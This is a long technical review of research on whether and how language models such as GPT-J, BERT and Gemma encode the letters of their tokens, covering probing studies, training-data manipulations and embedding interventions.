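Itzhak and Levy tested CharacterBERT, a variant of BERT that computes each word's vector from its letters. On whole words, with the strictest filter, the SpellingBee probe spelled 12.9% of test words from CharacterBERT's vectors and 9.9% from RoBERTa Base's. It spelled 1.6% from GloVe, an older set of standalone word vectors. CharacterBERT's score is far below the nearly 100% one might expect from vectors computed from letters. Either CharacterBERT discards much of the spelling, or its vectors encode the spelling in a form that the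 probe cannot learn to read from its training examples. Because the second is possible, a low exact-match score is weak evidence that letters are missing.

They then used the method in reverse, to add spelling information to a model before pretraining. They trained the embeddings of a new RoBERTa-Large together with SpellingBee until the embeddings encoded the tokens' spellings. A newly trained probe could spell 93.5% of held-out tokens from these embeddings, so SpellingBee can recover spelling well when the embeddings encode it in a suitable form. They then trained this model and an otherwise identical one with random initial embeddings to predict hidden words in English Wikipedia for 24 hours, or about 16,000 steps. After the first 1,000 steps, the two models' losses on held-out text never differed by more than 0.01.

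Starting with spelling information did not significantly improve the model's word prediction. Itzhak and Levy suggest that the model quickly learns whatever it needs to know about letters on its own. The result is equally consistent with the idea that predicting hidden words in an encyclopedia requires very little knowledge of letters, in which case training would not favor preserving or refining the spellings. The experiment measured only word prediction, so it doesn't show whether the same spelling information would help a model count or edit letters.

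### One probe for each letter

Kaushal and Mahowald used an easier task, which made the results simpler to compare across models. For each letter of the alphabet, they trained a non-linear probe to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains that letter. The probe for "o" should output yes for "cool" and no for "cat".

They gave each probe as many tokens with its letter as without it. Otherwise, a probe for z would look accurate if it always answered no, because most tokens have no z. They kept tokens with the same lemma together in either the training or the test data, as in Itzhak and Levy's strictest filter. For every model, they also trained a control probe on random vectors. They scored the probes by F1, on a scale from 0 to 100 where guessing gives about 50.

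GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, did best, with an F1 of 93.7 compared with 48.4 for its control. RoBERTa scored 86.4, GPT-2 84.3 and two versions of BERT 77 to 79, while the GloVe vectors scored only 66 to 68. The larger and better-trained models generally did better. A multilingual model scored 81 for both Latin and Cyrillic letters, 79 for Devanagari (the script of Hindi) and 76 for Arabic, but these tests did not include the precaution about lemmas.

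The GPT-J probes detected a letter 95.2% of the time when it came first in the token and 94.5% when it came second, and they did better than chance even on letters ten or more places in. This helps rule out the explanation that the model learned letters only from the many alphabetical lists in training text, which could teach it just the first letter of a word. The result also didn't depend on the token being common, since rare tokens were, if anything, slightly easier. Itzhak and Levy found that common tokens were easier to spell, but common tokens also tend to be short, and short tokens are easier to spell in full.

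Kaushal and Mahowald also tested whether a probe could tell from two GPT-J embeddings that one token's string occurs inside the other's, as "ome" does in "some". For every true pair, they made a false one by replacing the shorter string with another of the same length that does not occur in the longer token. The probe's F1 was 86.6 with GPT-J's embeddings and 70.0 with random vectors. Random vectors do so well because some strings, such as "en", occur inside many tokens and others, such as "emies", inside few, and a probe can memorise which strings are common. The gap of about 17 points is therefore the fair measure of what the embeddings contribute.

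Length is less useful as a shortcut in this test than in the letter test, because the true and false candidates have the same length. Meaning is more useful, because a string inside a word is often related in meaning to the word, as "sign" is to "signature", and a probe could recognise such pairs without any information about letters.

The main experiment has a similar weakness. The random vectors used as a control contain no information about letters, but they also contain none about meaning, grammar or token length. The control therefore shows that real embeddings contain something that correlates with letters, but it cannot show that they encode the letters themselves.

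### The letter z and the length of tokens

Sato and Sasano repeated Kaushal and Mahowald's letter test and got lower scores. They also argue, based on a chart in the original paper, that its headline figures for GPT-J, GPT-2 and BERT are the scores for a single letter, z.

Kaushal and Mahowald describe the 93.7 as an average over all 26 letters, but their own breakdown makes that hard to accept. The four hardest letters for GPT-J, u, a, o and e, scored between 83 and 86, so the other 22 would need to average at least 95 for the overall average to be 93.7. Yet they list j, w, x, q and z as the easiest letters because these scored over 93. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since "over 93" could mean 99, and the high detection rates for first and second letters fit the larger figure better. But detection rates don't count false alarms, and Sato and Sasano are probably right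 that 93.7 is not the average.

Sato and Sasano measured an accuracy of 88.0% for GPT-J across all letters. Part of the difference from Kaushal and Mahowald's 93.7 may come from their averaging methods. Kaushal and Mahowald report giving each letter equal weight, whereas Sato and Sasano pooled all the test examples. Pooling gives more weight to letters with many examples, including the vowels, which are the hardest, so an average with equal weights could be a little above 88%.

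Their second objection is that a probe can use token length to guess whether a token contains a given letter. If every letter in a text had an 11% chance of being an e, a three-letter token would contain an e about 30% of the time and a ten-letter token about 69% of the time. Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024), in *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, found that the embeddings of models trained on English and Japanese contain partial information about token length. Length also correlates with meaning, since the shortest words tend to be common function words like "the" and "of".

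Balancing the classes, as the 2022 study did, does not solve this problem, because tokens with an e are still longer on average than tokens without one. Sato and Sasano chose their examples so that both groups had the same distribution of lengths.

| Model | F1 in Kaushal and Mahowald | Accuracy in Sato and Sasano | Accuracy with length matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 88.0% | 84.0% |
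| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 79.4% | 75.5% |
| BERT (uncased) | 77.5 | 69.1% | 67.1% |

Matching for length lowered each model's score by 2 to 4 points. For GPT-J, the drop was about a tenth of its margin over guessing. Length was therefore a minor confound, and the main result of 2022 still holds. GPT-J's probes were wrong about 16% of the time on the corrected test, compared with roughly 6% implied by the headline figure.

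### How letter information gets into embeddings

Sato and Sasano trained small models on altered text to find out how embeddings come to reflect spelling. Their main model, nanoGPT, has 12 layers and was trained on about 13 billion tokens of web text. With length matched, probes on its embeddings were right 66.7% of the time, almost the same as for BERT. Accuracy was much higher for tokens of up to three letters (80.4%) than for those of seven or more (62.3%).

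They made two altered versions of the text. In the first, they consistently replaced each token in the vocabulary with its own random string, so that "she dreams she is dreaming" became "wij gkaswd wij dj qwdmfans". This preserves grammar and meaning, because "wij" occurs exactly where "she" did, but the spelling of "wij" no longer has any connection with its meaning. In the second version, they replaced each letter at random every time it occurred, so the two occurrences of "she" became "xwe" and "dmj". The only regularities left were the spaces and the capitals.

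They trained one set of models on subword tokens and another on whole words, with one token for each.

| Training text | Subword tokens | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random string for each token | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter random | 58.2% | 50.0% |

Even when a model processes only whole words, its embeddings contain some letter information on normal text. That information disappears when spelling has no connection with meaning, so it must come from that connection. For the subword model, Sato and Sasano expected 50% accuracy on random letters, because such text has no regularities to learn, but found 58.2%. The extra accuracy has to come from the tokenizer, so the subword model has a second source of letter information.

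#### Word endings and meaning

Word endings show the connection between spelling and meaning most plainly. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that about 12% of American English words contain a y but 85% of adverbs do, because so many adverbs end in "-ly". A probe could therefore predict y fairly well from an embedding that encodes only that a token is an adverb. The four GPT-J tokens that the y probe was most confident about were "lly", "selectively", "subtly" and "mechanically".

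To measure how accurate such guesses could be, they trained probes on only two grammatical features, the part of speech and whether the token is a name. With labels from standard software, F1 was only 52.3, compared with 49.7 for a control with shuffled features. But the software works on whole words and labels fragments like "lly" poorly. When they used a tagger they had trained on GPT-J's embeddings, F1 rose to 61.2. The probes did best on s and y, as expected, since many plurals end in s and many adverbs end in y.

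That second figure could be too high, since the tagger uses GPT-J's embeddings and its output might contain information about letters as well as grammar. A tagger based on BERT, with no access to GPT-J, reached 59.8, so any overestimate is probably small. Word class thus accounts for perhaps 10 points above chance, which is far short of GPT-J's score, even if one uses 88 instead of 93.7.

Sato and Sasano studied word endings by changing the training text. They retrained the whole-word model, which had scored 61.2%, on text without inflections, where "books" becomes "book" and "walked" becomes "walk". Accuracy fell to 58.2%. When they also removed endings that form new words, such as "-ful" and "-tion", it fell to 57.3%.

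Meaning can reveal letters elsewhere in a word too. "Slip", "slide" and "slope" all start with "sl" and suggest sliding, while "grab", "grasp" and "grip" start with "gr" and suggest holding. If such words have similar embeddings, a probe for l trained on "slip" could use that similarity to detect the l in "slide". Sato and Sasano removed this cue by grouping tokens by the letter before the target, so that a probe tested on l after s was never trained on l after s. Accuracy dropped from 61.2% to 57.3%, or to 57.8% when they grouped tokens by the letter after the target.

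Each of these losses is 3 to 4 of the 11 points by which the whole-word model exceeded chance. The losses can't be added up, because an ending like "-ed" is both a grammatical marker and a pair of neighbouring letters. Accuracy stayed above chance in every case.

#### Merge rules

The order in which byte-pair encoding merges letters affects which tokens can appear next to each other. If the merge of t with h is near the top of the list, the tokenizer will usually join a t to the h after it before either can join anything else, so a token that ends in t will seldom precede one that begins with h. Pairs lower on the list are split between two tokens much more often. To predict the next token, a model must learn which tokens follow which, and these patterns depend on the letters at the tokens' edges.

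Sato and Sasano tested this with a tokenizer they designed, whose vocabulary contained every string of one to three lowercase letters, with and without a leading space. They used it to tokenize text with random letters and trained nanoGPT on the result. The probes reached 62.4% accuracy. They then replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which destroyed only the patterns left by the merges, and accuracy fell to 50.1%.

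The results for individual letter positions support the explanation. In tokens that begin a word, the probes identified the first letter correctly 49.8% of the time, the second 54.4% and the third 90.6%. The first letter follows a space, where the token boundary is fixed regardless of the merges, while the third adjoins the next token. In tokens from inside a word, the first and third letters both adjoin other tokens, and the probes identified them correctly 73.8% and 72.5% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the middle letter.

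#### Spelling constraints

English restricts which letters can follow which. "Ck" almost never begins a word, and it usually comes after a short vowel, as in "back" and "pocket". A model that has learned which fragments can follow "po" has therefore learned something about the letters in those fragments.

To separate this effect from merge rules, Sato and Sasano used a tokenizer that has no merges and cuts every word into three-letter pieces, so that "enterprise" becomes "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". They trained on normal text and tested tokens of up to three letters. The probes were right 80.3% of the time for pieces from inside a word, but only 50.1% of the time, which is chance, for pieces at the start. Sato and Sasano attribute the difference to spelling constraints, because the first piece of a word has no earlier piece to constrain it.

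The score of exactly chance is still puzzling. "Ent" constrains what comes after it, so the next piece should contain some information about it. This group also includes short whole words such as "the", and the whole-word model did pick up some letter information on normal text. Spelling constraints probably matter a lot inside words, but the size of the gap does not isolate their effect.

An ordinary byte-pair tokenizer scored 75.3% on tokens at the start of a word, 25 points more than fixed three-letter cuts. Sato and Sasano attribute this gap to merge rules. Some of it may instead come from the tokens' meanings, since byte-pair encoding tends to produce whole words and common prefixes, while fixed cuts produce fragments.

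#### The same word in different pieces

Kaushal and Mahowald also propose that models could learn spelling because the same word is tokenized in many ways. GPT-J's tokenizer encodes "dictionary" as one token after a space but as "d" and "ictionary" without one, and it splits "dictionaries" and the misspelling "dicionary" differently again. They estimated that in a sixth of the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J, a long common word occurs in over 200 different segmentations on average, mostly because of misspellings and variants. A model could learn separately that each of these sequences means roughly the same thing, but learning how the tokens are spelled would be more general because it would also cover segmentations that don't appear in its training data.

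If models learn about letters from seeing words split into tokens in different ways, more varied segmentation should lead to more letter information. Kaushal and Mahowald tested this prediction on simple word vectors trained on a small part of the Pile. With GPT-J's normal tokenizer, the probe's F1 was 63.2. When they split 5% of words at random into another valid pair of tokens, it rose to 66.0. At 50% it fell to 62.3, probably because each token then occurred too rarely in such a small text. The gain was consistent across repeated runs but small, and they present it as a proof of concept. They did not train a full language model this way.

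#### What the small models leave unexplained

Together, these routes explain the 66.7% accuracy of nanoGPT, a small model, better than they explain GPT-J's 84.0%. A larger model trained on more text may make fuller use of the same cues. NanoGPT's accuracy was still rising during training, from 61.4% at the first checkpoint to 66.7% at the last. A larger model may also learn from text that spells words out, such as word lists and spelling rules. Sato and Sasano acknowledge that they did not remove such text from their training data, and that the cues larger models use remain unclear.

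The routes also differ in what they leave in the vector. Patterns from merge rules depend on particular letters at particular edges, so a vector that reflects them contains information about letters, even if the model learned it indirectly. Word class only correlates with spelling, so a probe that relies on it will predict the y in "subtly" but miss the y in "yacht", and may wrongly predict one in "often" because it is also an adverb.

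### From presence to counts

With length matched, probes on GPT-J's embeddings detect whether a token contains a given letter with 84% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The embeddings must therefore contain information about letters or about properties correlated with them. Probes on grammatical features are much less accurate. Tokenization therefore does not keep all letter information out of a model, although the information the probes find is incomplete and partly reflects correlates such as word class. Determining whether GPT-J uses any of this information requires interventions on the vectors.

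The probes in Kaushal and Mahowald's study test only whether a letter is present, so "berry" and "bery" have the same label for every letter of the alphabet. Even perfectly accurate probes would not show that the embeddings distinguish one r from two, and counting letters requires that distinction.

Probing for whether a letter is present also doesn't test letter order. SpellingBee must produce the letters in order, and its 16% to 20% accuracy suggests that the full sequence is recoverable for a minority of tokens, with some help from what the probe itself has learned about English spelling. Hiraoka and Okazaki concluded that embeddings contain no information about which characters are in which positions, which seems too strong given that result. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), a linear probe could not extract letters from embeddings at all, and the experiments use a separate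 non-linear probe for each position.

Probes for letter counts are also open to confounds, because other facts about a word can help predict the count. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained linear probes on 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to predict, from the model's hidden state at the end of the question, how many times a given letter occurs in a word. For comparison, they trained simple predictors using only facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. In the first version of the task, with three solved examples in the prompt, the probes beat the best of these predictors in only 2 of the 16 models.

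The problem was the choice of words. A letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so word length alone predicted the count 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always giving the most common answer. After Acharya and colleagues balanced the lengths, two other shortcuts remained. About half the questions with the answer three were about the letter e, so the letter in the question predicted the count 46% of the time. The number of repeated letters in the word predicted it 59% of the time, since a word without repeats can only give a count of one.

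The probes won in most models only after the researchers had removed all three shortcuts. They then won in 14 of 16 models with examples in the prompt and in all 16 without. Even then, a predictor given only which letters the word contains got the count right 40% of the time, compared with 27% for always giving the most common answer. A probe can therefore appear to detect letter counts when it detects only which letters are present, so its accuracy must be clearly above 40% to show anything more.

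These probes read a hidden state after the model had processed a question, so their success does not show that the counts were in the embeddings. Acharya and colleagues came closer to showing this with a different task in the same study. They placed each word in a neutral sentence with no question and trained probes on the word's own tokens to name its most frequent letter. They left out words with ties, so the answer was always a letter that occurs at least twice. The probes beat the predictors based on length and letter set in all 16 models, by an average of 16.5 percentage points, and 82% of that advantage was already present in the token embeddings.

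This is the best sign so far that embeddings contain some information about repeats, but Acharya and colleagues split the training and test data by word, not by token, so the same token could appear in both. A probe trained on words ending in the token "ness" can learn to answer s whenever that token appears, without reading any spelling from the vector. The token-level count probe in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* avoids this problem because its training and test data share no tokens.

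## First letters in GPT-J: probing, prompting and intervention

A probe can find letter information in GPT-J's embeddings, but testing whether the model uses that information requires changing the embeddings. Watkins and Bloom (2023) did this in a study posted on the web forum LessWrong. They compared a probe's output for a token's embedding with GPT-J's answers about that token before and after they altered the embedding.

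### Spelling a word and failing a question about it

Watkins and Bloom wanted a letter question that GPT-J could answer in a single forward pass, so that they could trace the answer back to one altered vector. The obvious choice was to ask whether a token contains a given letter. Their prompt gave two solved examples ("human" has no e, "rabbit" has a b) and then asked about a new pair, such as "peace" and g. GPT-J had to output Y or N as the next token.

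When asked whether a token contained a given letter, GPT-J did little better than guessing and tended to output Y whatever the question was. Changing the number of solved examples did not help. Yet GPT-J could often spell the same tokens, and its misspellings often included the letter in question. When the prompt asked for a list of the token's letters in any order, the list also tended to give the right answer.

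Edman and colleagues later found the same pattern in larger models. Watkins and Bloom suggest it arises because spelling takes several forward passes, while the yes-or-no question allows only one.

Although GPT-J always answered Y, the letters may still have had a small effect on its output. The model learned only to continue text, not to follow instructions, and a strong preference for Y could hide that effect. N could have become somewhat more likely whenever the letter was absent without ever overtaking Y. Comparing the probability of N for present and absent letters would test this.

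The ability of such models to spell at all came as a surprise. In 2022, Google researchers coined the term "spelling miracle" for accurate spelling by models that never receive letters. An earlier forum post named after the term, *The "spelling miracle"* (2023), tested a version of GPT-3, which has the same vocabulary as GPT-J, on about 60% of its tokens. With one solved example in the prompt, the model spelled about 85% of them correctly. Many of the errors had the right beginning and ending or matched the sound of the word, such as "Nickson" for "Nixon".

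The post illustrates how hard this is by imagining a person locked in a room with a vast English library in which every token appears only as a number. The person could start from the few places where a text spells out a word, use alphabetical lists to work out how other words begin, and use rhymes to guess how they end. Learning from such sources might produce errors like those GPT-3 made, but the post presents this as speculation and does not test it.

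Spelling a token takes a series of predictions, each with up to 27 options (the 26 letters and a stop). The first prediction needs only one forward pass and doesn't depend on earlier letters. Watkins and Bloom therefore switched from asking whether a token contains a letter to asking which letter it begins with.

### Letter directions in the embeddings

They used linear probes. GPT-J's embeddings have 4,096 entries, and for an embedding x a linear probe computes

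w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆ + b

and answers yes if the result is positive. The weights w form a vector of the same size as the embedding, so they define a direction in the same space. The further an embedding extends in that direction, the higher its score. This makes interventions simple, since a researcher can move an embedding along w and see whether the model's answer changes. The non-linear presence probes of 2022 do not provide a single direction of this kind.

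Watkins and Bloom first trained 26 linear probes to detect whether a token contains a given letter. The probes' F1 scores were surprisingly close to those of the non-linear probes, and higher for j, q, x and z. A non-linear probe can do anything a linear one can, so it should score at least as well. Watkins and Bloom suspect overfitting, because they computed the scores over the whole token set, including the tokens used for training. Overfitting would raise scores most for rare letters, since a probe has only a few positive examples of each to memorise.

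Token length, which Sato and Sasano later controlled for, could also have helped these probes. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, an interpretability exercise, describes a direction in a model's embeddings that tracks the number of characters in a token, and a linear probe could use such a direction.

For first letters, Watkins and Bloom trained 26 more probes. They measured the cosine similarity between each token's embedding and each probe's direction (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and -1 for opposite vectors), then chose the letter with the highest similarity. This gave the right first letter for 98.7% of the 46,893 tokens that consist only of English letters, ignoring capitals and leading spaces.

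The researchers then prompted GPT-J with text that stated that "heaven" begins with H and "same" begins with S, and left the letter blank for a third token. GPT-J filled in the right letter for 96.7% of more than 20,000 tokens.

The embeddings point only very slightly towards the right letter. In a follow-up post, *Mapping the semantic void*, Watkins (2023) gives the angle between the embedding of "icon" and the direction for I as 88.2 degrees, a cosine of about 0.03. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative, so 0.03 would be unremarkable for a single pair. Strikingly, though, the right letter ranks first for nearly every token, and for most tokens it is also the only one of the 26 letters with a positive cosine.

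The directions must track letters to a large extent, though they may also reflect how words sound, since Watkins and Bloom note that letter information may correlate with phonetic information. A direction for sound alone would not separate "cat" from "kit", and so many English words begin with a hard c that the method could not reach 98.7% if its directions tracked only sound.

Watkins and Bloom took the two similar scores as a hint that GPT-J uses these directions. This is weak evidence, because any two methods that are nearly always right will have similar scores, however they work. The two methods also failed mostly on different tokens, which would be odd if GPT-J were making the same comparison as the probes. The probes' 98.7% score, like the presence scores, includes the training tokens, so the score on unseen tokens would probably be somewhat lower. Most of the score must still reflect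 a real regularity, because a probe with 4,096 weights could not memorise arbitrary labels for nearly 47,000 tokens.

The evidence from the interventions does not depend on how well the probe generalises. If moving an embedding along a direction changes GPT-J's answer in a specific way, that direction plays a causal role in the answer.

### Removing the first letter

Let e be a token's embedding and p the direction for its first letter, scaled to length 1. The product e·p measures how far e extends along p. Watkins and Bloom replaced e with

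e' = e − k(e·p)p

and varied k. At k = 0 the embedding is unchanged. At k = 1 it has no component along p, and at k = 2 the original component is reversed. Larger values push the embedding further away from the letter's direction. They put e' in the prompt in place of the token's own embedding and asked for the first letter as before.

| k | Closest direction gives the wrong letter | GPT-J gives the wrong letter |
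|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 25.6% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 25.2% |

GPT-J's results at k = 1 and k = 2 come from just over 1,000 random tokens. Removing the component at k = 1 lowered its first-letter accuracy by only about two percentage points, from 96.7% to about 94.5%.

One reason is that k = 1 does not remove all the information along p. Tokens that don't begin with p usually have a slightly negative component along the direction for P, so setting the component of "peace" to zero leaves it higher than expected for a token with a different first letter. For about three quarters of tokens, zero was still the highest of the 26 values. Setting the component to its average over all tokens would have removed the information more cleanly.

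This can't explain why GPT-J still answered correctly about three times in four at k = 2, where the component is negative and the closest-direction method fails on nearly every token. On average, k had to be about four times as large to change GPT-J's answer as to change the closest-direction method's answer.

At k = 2, 91% of GPT-J's wrong answers were another letter from the same token, most often the second. Watkins and Bloom also tried values of k up to 29 and recorded the first wrong answer for each token. It was the token's second letter in 42% of cases, the third in 24% and the fourth in 11%. Only 14% were letters not in the token. For "neg", the answer changed from N to E at k = 5, and for "racial" it changed from R to C at k = 8. For "contact", GPT-J still answered C at k = 29.

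General damage to the embedding would not produce this pattern, since a random wrong letter would usually not be in the token. The first-letter directions explain part of it, because a token's later letters often rank high among the 26 directions too. But at k = 2, 44% of the closest-direction method's errors were letters from outside the token, compared with 9% of GPT-J's. GPT-J therefore seems to have better information about a token's other letters than these 26 directions provide. The comparison is rough, since GPT-J's errors come only from the quarter of tokens whose answers changed most easily.

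#### Whether the word keeps its meaning

If the push made the embedding unreadable, GPT-J would also lose the first letter. To check for this, Watkins and Bloom used the altered embeddings to ask GPT-J for a typical definition of each of 189 words. These were whole words for which GPT-J's first wrong answer had been the second letter. In almost all cases, GPT-J could still define the word at values of k well beyond the one at which the first letter changed.

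For "hatred", GPT-J switched from H to A at k = 2 but still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike or hostility at k = 10. At k = 20 the definition became circular, and at k = 40 it was "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Watkins found that definitions decay in this way when an embedding moves far enough from the average embedding in any direction, so the decay has nothing to do with letters. GPT-J gives almost the same definition as at k = 40 when the quotation marks are empty, which suggests that this definition is a default for a missing word.

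The check shows that GPT-J can lose a word's first letter while keeping its meaning, but the loss may not be specific to the letter's direction. First letters might be easier to disturb than meanings whichever direction the embeddings move. Moving the embeddings the same distance in random directions and then prompting GPT-J for the first letter would test this directly, but Watkins and Bloom report random pushes only for definitions.

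### Adding a different first letter

The reverse experiment is less open to this objection. For each of 100 random tokens, Watkins and Bloom picked three random letters and, in separate trials, added a small multiple of each letter's probe vector. In about 94% of the 300 trials, GPT-J then gave the added letter as the token's first letter. When they added the vector for D, W or L to "bit", GPT-J gave that letter as the word's first letter but still defined the word as a unit of information.

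In all 18 failures, GPT-J gave the original first letter. All but two involved Q, X, Y or Z, which have the shortest probe vectors, so adding the same multiple of the vector moved the embedding less. When Watkins and Bloom moved every embedding the same distance, the success rate rose to 98%. They also tried half and twice that distance.

| Length of the push | GPT-J gives the added letter | Definitions |
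|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Almost never | Mostly accurate |
| 0.61 | 98% | Some drift |
| 1.21 | About 100% | Mostly lost |

Random damage could make GPT-J give a wrong letter, but not the specific one that the experimenters had chosen from the 25 wrong letters. GPT-J therefore uses the first-letter information along these directions, which the probing studies of 2021 and 2022 could not show.

The size of the push limits what we can conclude about how GPT-J normally works. GPT-J's embeddings have a length of about 2, so with a cosine of 0.03, "icon" extends only about 0.06 along the direction for I. If that is typical, the push that worked was about ten times as large as a token's natural component along a letter's direction, and a push five times as large as that component almost never worked. So although a very strong signal along a letter's direction can determine the answer, a signal of ordinary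 strength probably contributes little. The removal at k = 1 changed few answers, which also suggests this.

### Other routes to the first letter

Watkins and Bloom conclude that the cosine similarities are "a major factor" in how GPT-J predicts first letters, but that other mechanisms must also be involved. Their results support the second claim better than the first. After they removed the component along p, GPT-J could still have found the first letter in at least two ways.

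The embedding may contain the same information in other directions. A probe learns the direction that best separates the tokens, but the model's own layers may use a different one. When Elazar and colleagues removed a property from BERT, they removed all the directions that linear probes could use to predict it. Watkins and Bloom removed one direction per token and did not train new probes on the altered embeddings. New probes might well have recovered the first letter.

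GPT-J may also recognise the token and then retrieve its spelling in later layers, as it retrieves other facts about a word. At k = 1, the embedding of "icon" moves by only about 0.06, whereas two random token embeddings are about 1.4 apart on average, so the altered vector is still much closer to "icon" than to almost any other token. If the spelling is stored in the layers and not in the embedding, removing a letter's direction from the embedding would do little harm to GPT-J's spelling.

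Both accounts predict that correct answers persist at k = 1, so these experiments cannot distinguish between them. Doing so requires intervening on the hidden states in later layers.

Commenters on *Mapping the semantic void* also noted that the geometry does not account for layer normalisation. GPT-J rescales each vector to a standard size before a layer processes it, so a large change in one direction shrinks everything else in the vector. The results for large k therefore reflect both the letter's direction and a general weakening of the token's other information. This hardly matters at k = 1 or 2, because the change is tiny relative to the embedding's length.

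### A related test in Gemma

The evidence so far comes from a forum post about one model from 2021, with a single prompt for first letters. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) supports part of it. That study also used first letters, but in Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It isn't a fully independent replication, since Bloom co-wrote it.

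They trained linear probes on hidden states at the token's position, not on embeddings, and tested them on the 20% of tokens held out of training. This avoids the main weakness of the GPT-J scores. They mainly studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. In an early layer, they found a component that was active for most tokens that begin with s, but not for "short". A second component, specific to "short", was active instead.

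The component for "short" points only slightly in the direction of the S probe, with a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main S component's. But it was about five times as strong on this token, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. When Chanin and colleagues set it to zero, the gap between Gemma's score for S and its average score for the other letters changed much more than when they removed any other component. Once they had taken out the part that lies along the S direction, removing the rest of the component had no significant effect.

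Gemma's answer therefore depended on the part of the component along the letter's direction, and not on the rest of what the component represents about "short". This result is more precise than the one from GPT-J, where the answer usually survived the removal, though the detailed demonstration covers only one word. The two results are compatible, because a model could retrieve a token's first letter from several sources in its first layers and write it along one direction in the hidden state, where later layers read it. Removing that direction from the embedding would then have little effect on the answer, while removing it a few layers later would have a large effect.

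Other models' embeddings may not resemble GPT-J's, because linear probes failed on the newer models tested in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*.

### Why the result does not extend to presence or count

GPT-J output the correct first letter for nearly every token in a single forward pass, but it could not reliably identify whether a token contained a given letter. Linear probes for letter presence recovered much of the information needed to do so. By that measure, GPT-J encodes information that its answers do not reflect. It is unknown whether GPT-J uses this information, because Watkins and Bloom intervened only on first letters. An intervention is informative only if the model answers the question correctly beforehand.

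The two questions also require different computations. To name the first letter, GPT-J can output whichever letter has the strongest signal. To answer whether "peace" contains a g, it has to find the signal for the letter named in the prompt and determine whether it is strong enough for a yes. This is harder for letters late in the token. In the removal experiments, the share of answers that switched to a given letter roughly halved with each position, which suggests that later letters have weaker signals.

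Spelling a token is much more like naming its first letter than answering a yes-or-no question about it, because each step requires one letter and the letters already written show which position comes next. GPT-J's success with first letters therefore helps explain why it can spell tokens that it cannot answer such questions about.

Counting letters requires still more information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a letter adds 1 to its own signal if it comes first in a token, ½ if it comes second, ¼ if third and ⅛ if fourth. The two r's in "berry" then give a signal of ¼ + ⅛ = ⅜, while the single r in "brown" gives ½. A model that used only the signal's strength would assign more r's to "brown" than to "berry". To recover the count, it would also need the letters' positions.

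Watkins and Bloom report that linear probes can also detect, with varying success, how many letters a token has and how many different letters it has. For "berry" these numbers are five and four, which imply that one letter is repeated but not which one.

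## Spelling out a token, layer by layer

When Watkins and Bloom removed a first letter's direction from GPT-J's embeddings, the model usually still gave the right letter. One possible reason is that GPT-J identifies the token and retrieves its spelling in later layers. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), Tatsuya Hiraoka and Kentaro Inui examined the later layers of four newer models. They conclude that the embeddings hold only part of a token's spelling and that the middle and upper layers reconstruct the rest.

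### Spelling from three examples

Hiraoka and Inui tested LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber, an open research model with 6.7 billion parameters. From each model's vocabulary, they took every token that begins a word and consists of at least five letters, all lowercase. Amber, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, had 6,130 of these, and the other models had between 18,973 and 47,833. Some were word fragments, such as "somew" and "immedi". Hiraoka and Inui left out words made of several tokens because a short token, such as a separate "s" at the end of "tokens", reveals its letter.

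Each prompt spelled out three other tokens, with spaces between the letters, and then gave the target token and a colon. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens without error, and Amber spelled 58.9%. Each model had its own set of tokens, so the scores are not strictly comparable. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later position but stayed above 70% up to the fifth letter.

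In preliminary trials, models of about 3 billion parameters spelled too poorly to be included. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) had also found near-perfect spelling only in sufficiently large models.

Long tokens were about as easy to spell in full as short ones. This is surprising, since every extra letter is another chance to make a mistake. Perhaps the last letters of a long word are easy to guess once the model has written the others.

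### The first five letters in the embedding

To find out how much of this spelling is already in the embedding, Hiraoka and Inui trained a separate non-linear probe for each of a token's first five letters, with all 26 letters as possible answers. They trained each probe on a random 90% of the tokens and tested it on the other 10%, repeating this ten times with different test tokens.

In LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time. Guessing would do far worse, because even s, the most common first letter, begins only about 9% of the alphabetic tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. Accuracy declined with each later letter. In Amber, accuracy was much lower even for the first letter.

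The random split probably makes these scores too high, since Itzhak and Levy's spelling scores fell by about half when they removed similar and related tokens from the training data. A stricter split would support the conclusion that embeddings reveal little about later letters, but it might also lower the 80% figure for the first letter.

### Presence, position and linear probes

The June 2025 preprint presents these results under the heading "Embeddings do not Know Characters". That heading seems to contradict Kaushal and Mahowald, whose probes detected letters in GPT-J's embeddings. The November 2025 published version narrows the claim to embeddings not knowing "All Compositional Characters", which is much easier to reconcile with the earlier work.

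Most of the conflict arises because the two studies tested different things. Kaushal and Mahowald asked whether a letter occurs anywhere in a token, and their probes detected second letters almost as often as first letters. Hiraoka and Inui asked which letter is in a given place. An embedding could reveal that "language" contains a u without revealing that the u comes fifth, so presence probes can do equally well at every position while position probes get steadily worse at later positions. The published version cites the presence study as evidence that models often fail to identify a letter at a fixed position, which that study did not test.

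Itzhak and Levy's SpellingBee results are consistent with this, since the probe had to produce the letters in order and spelled only a minority of tokens in full.

Two studies still disagree about whether linear probes can extract letters from embeddings. Hiraoka and Inui state in a footnote that a linear classifier could not, though they give no score. In GPT-J, the linear directions that Watkins and Bloom found gave the correct first letter for 98.7% of tokens. Both studies included first letters, so the difference between presence and position cannot explain the disagreement.

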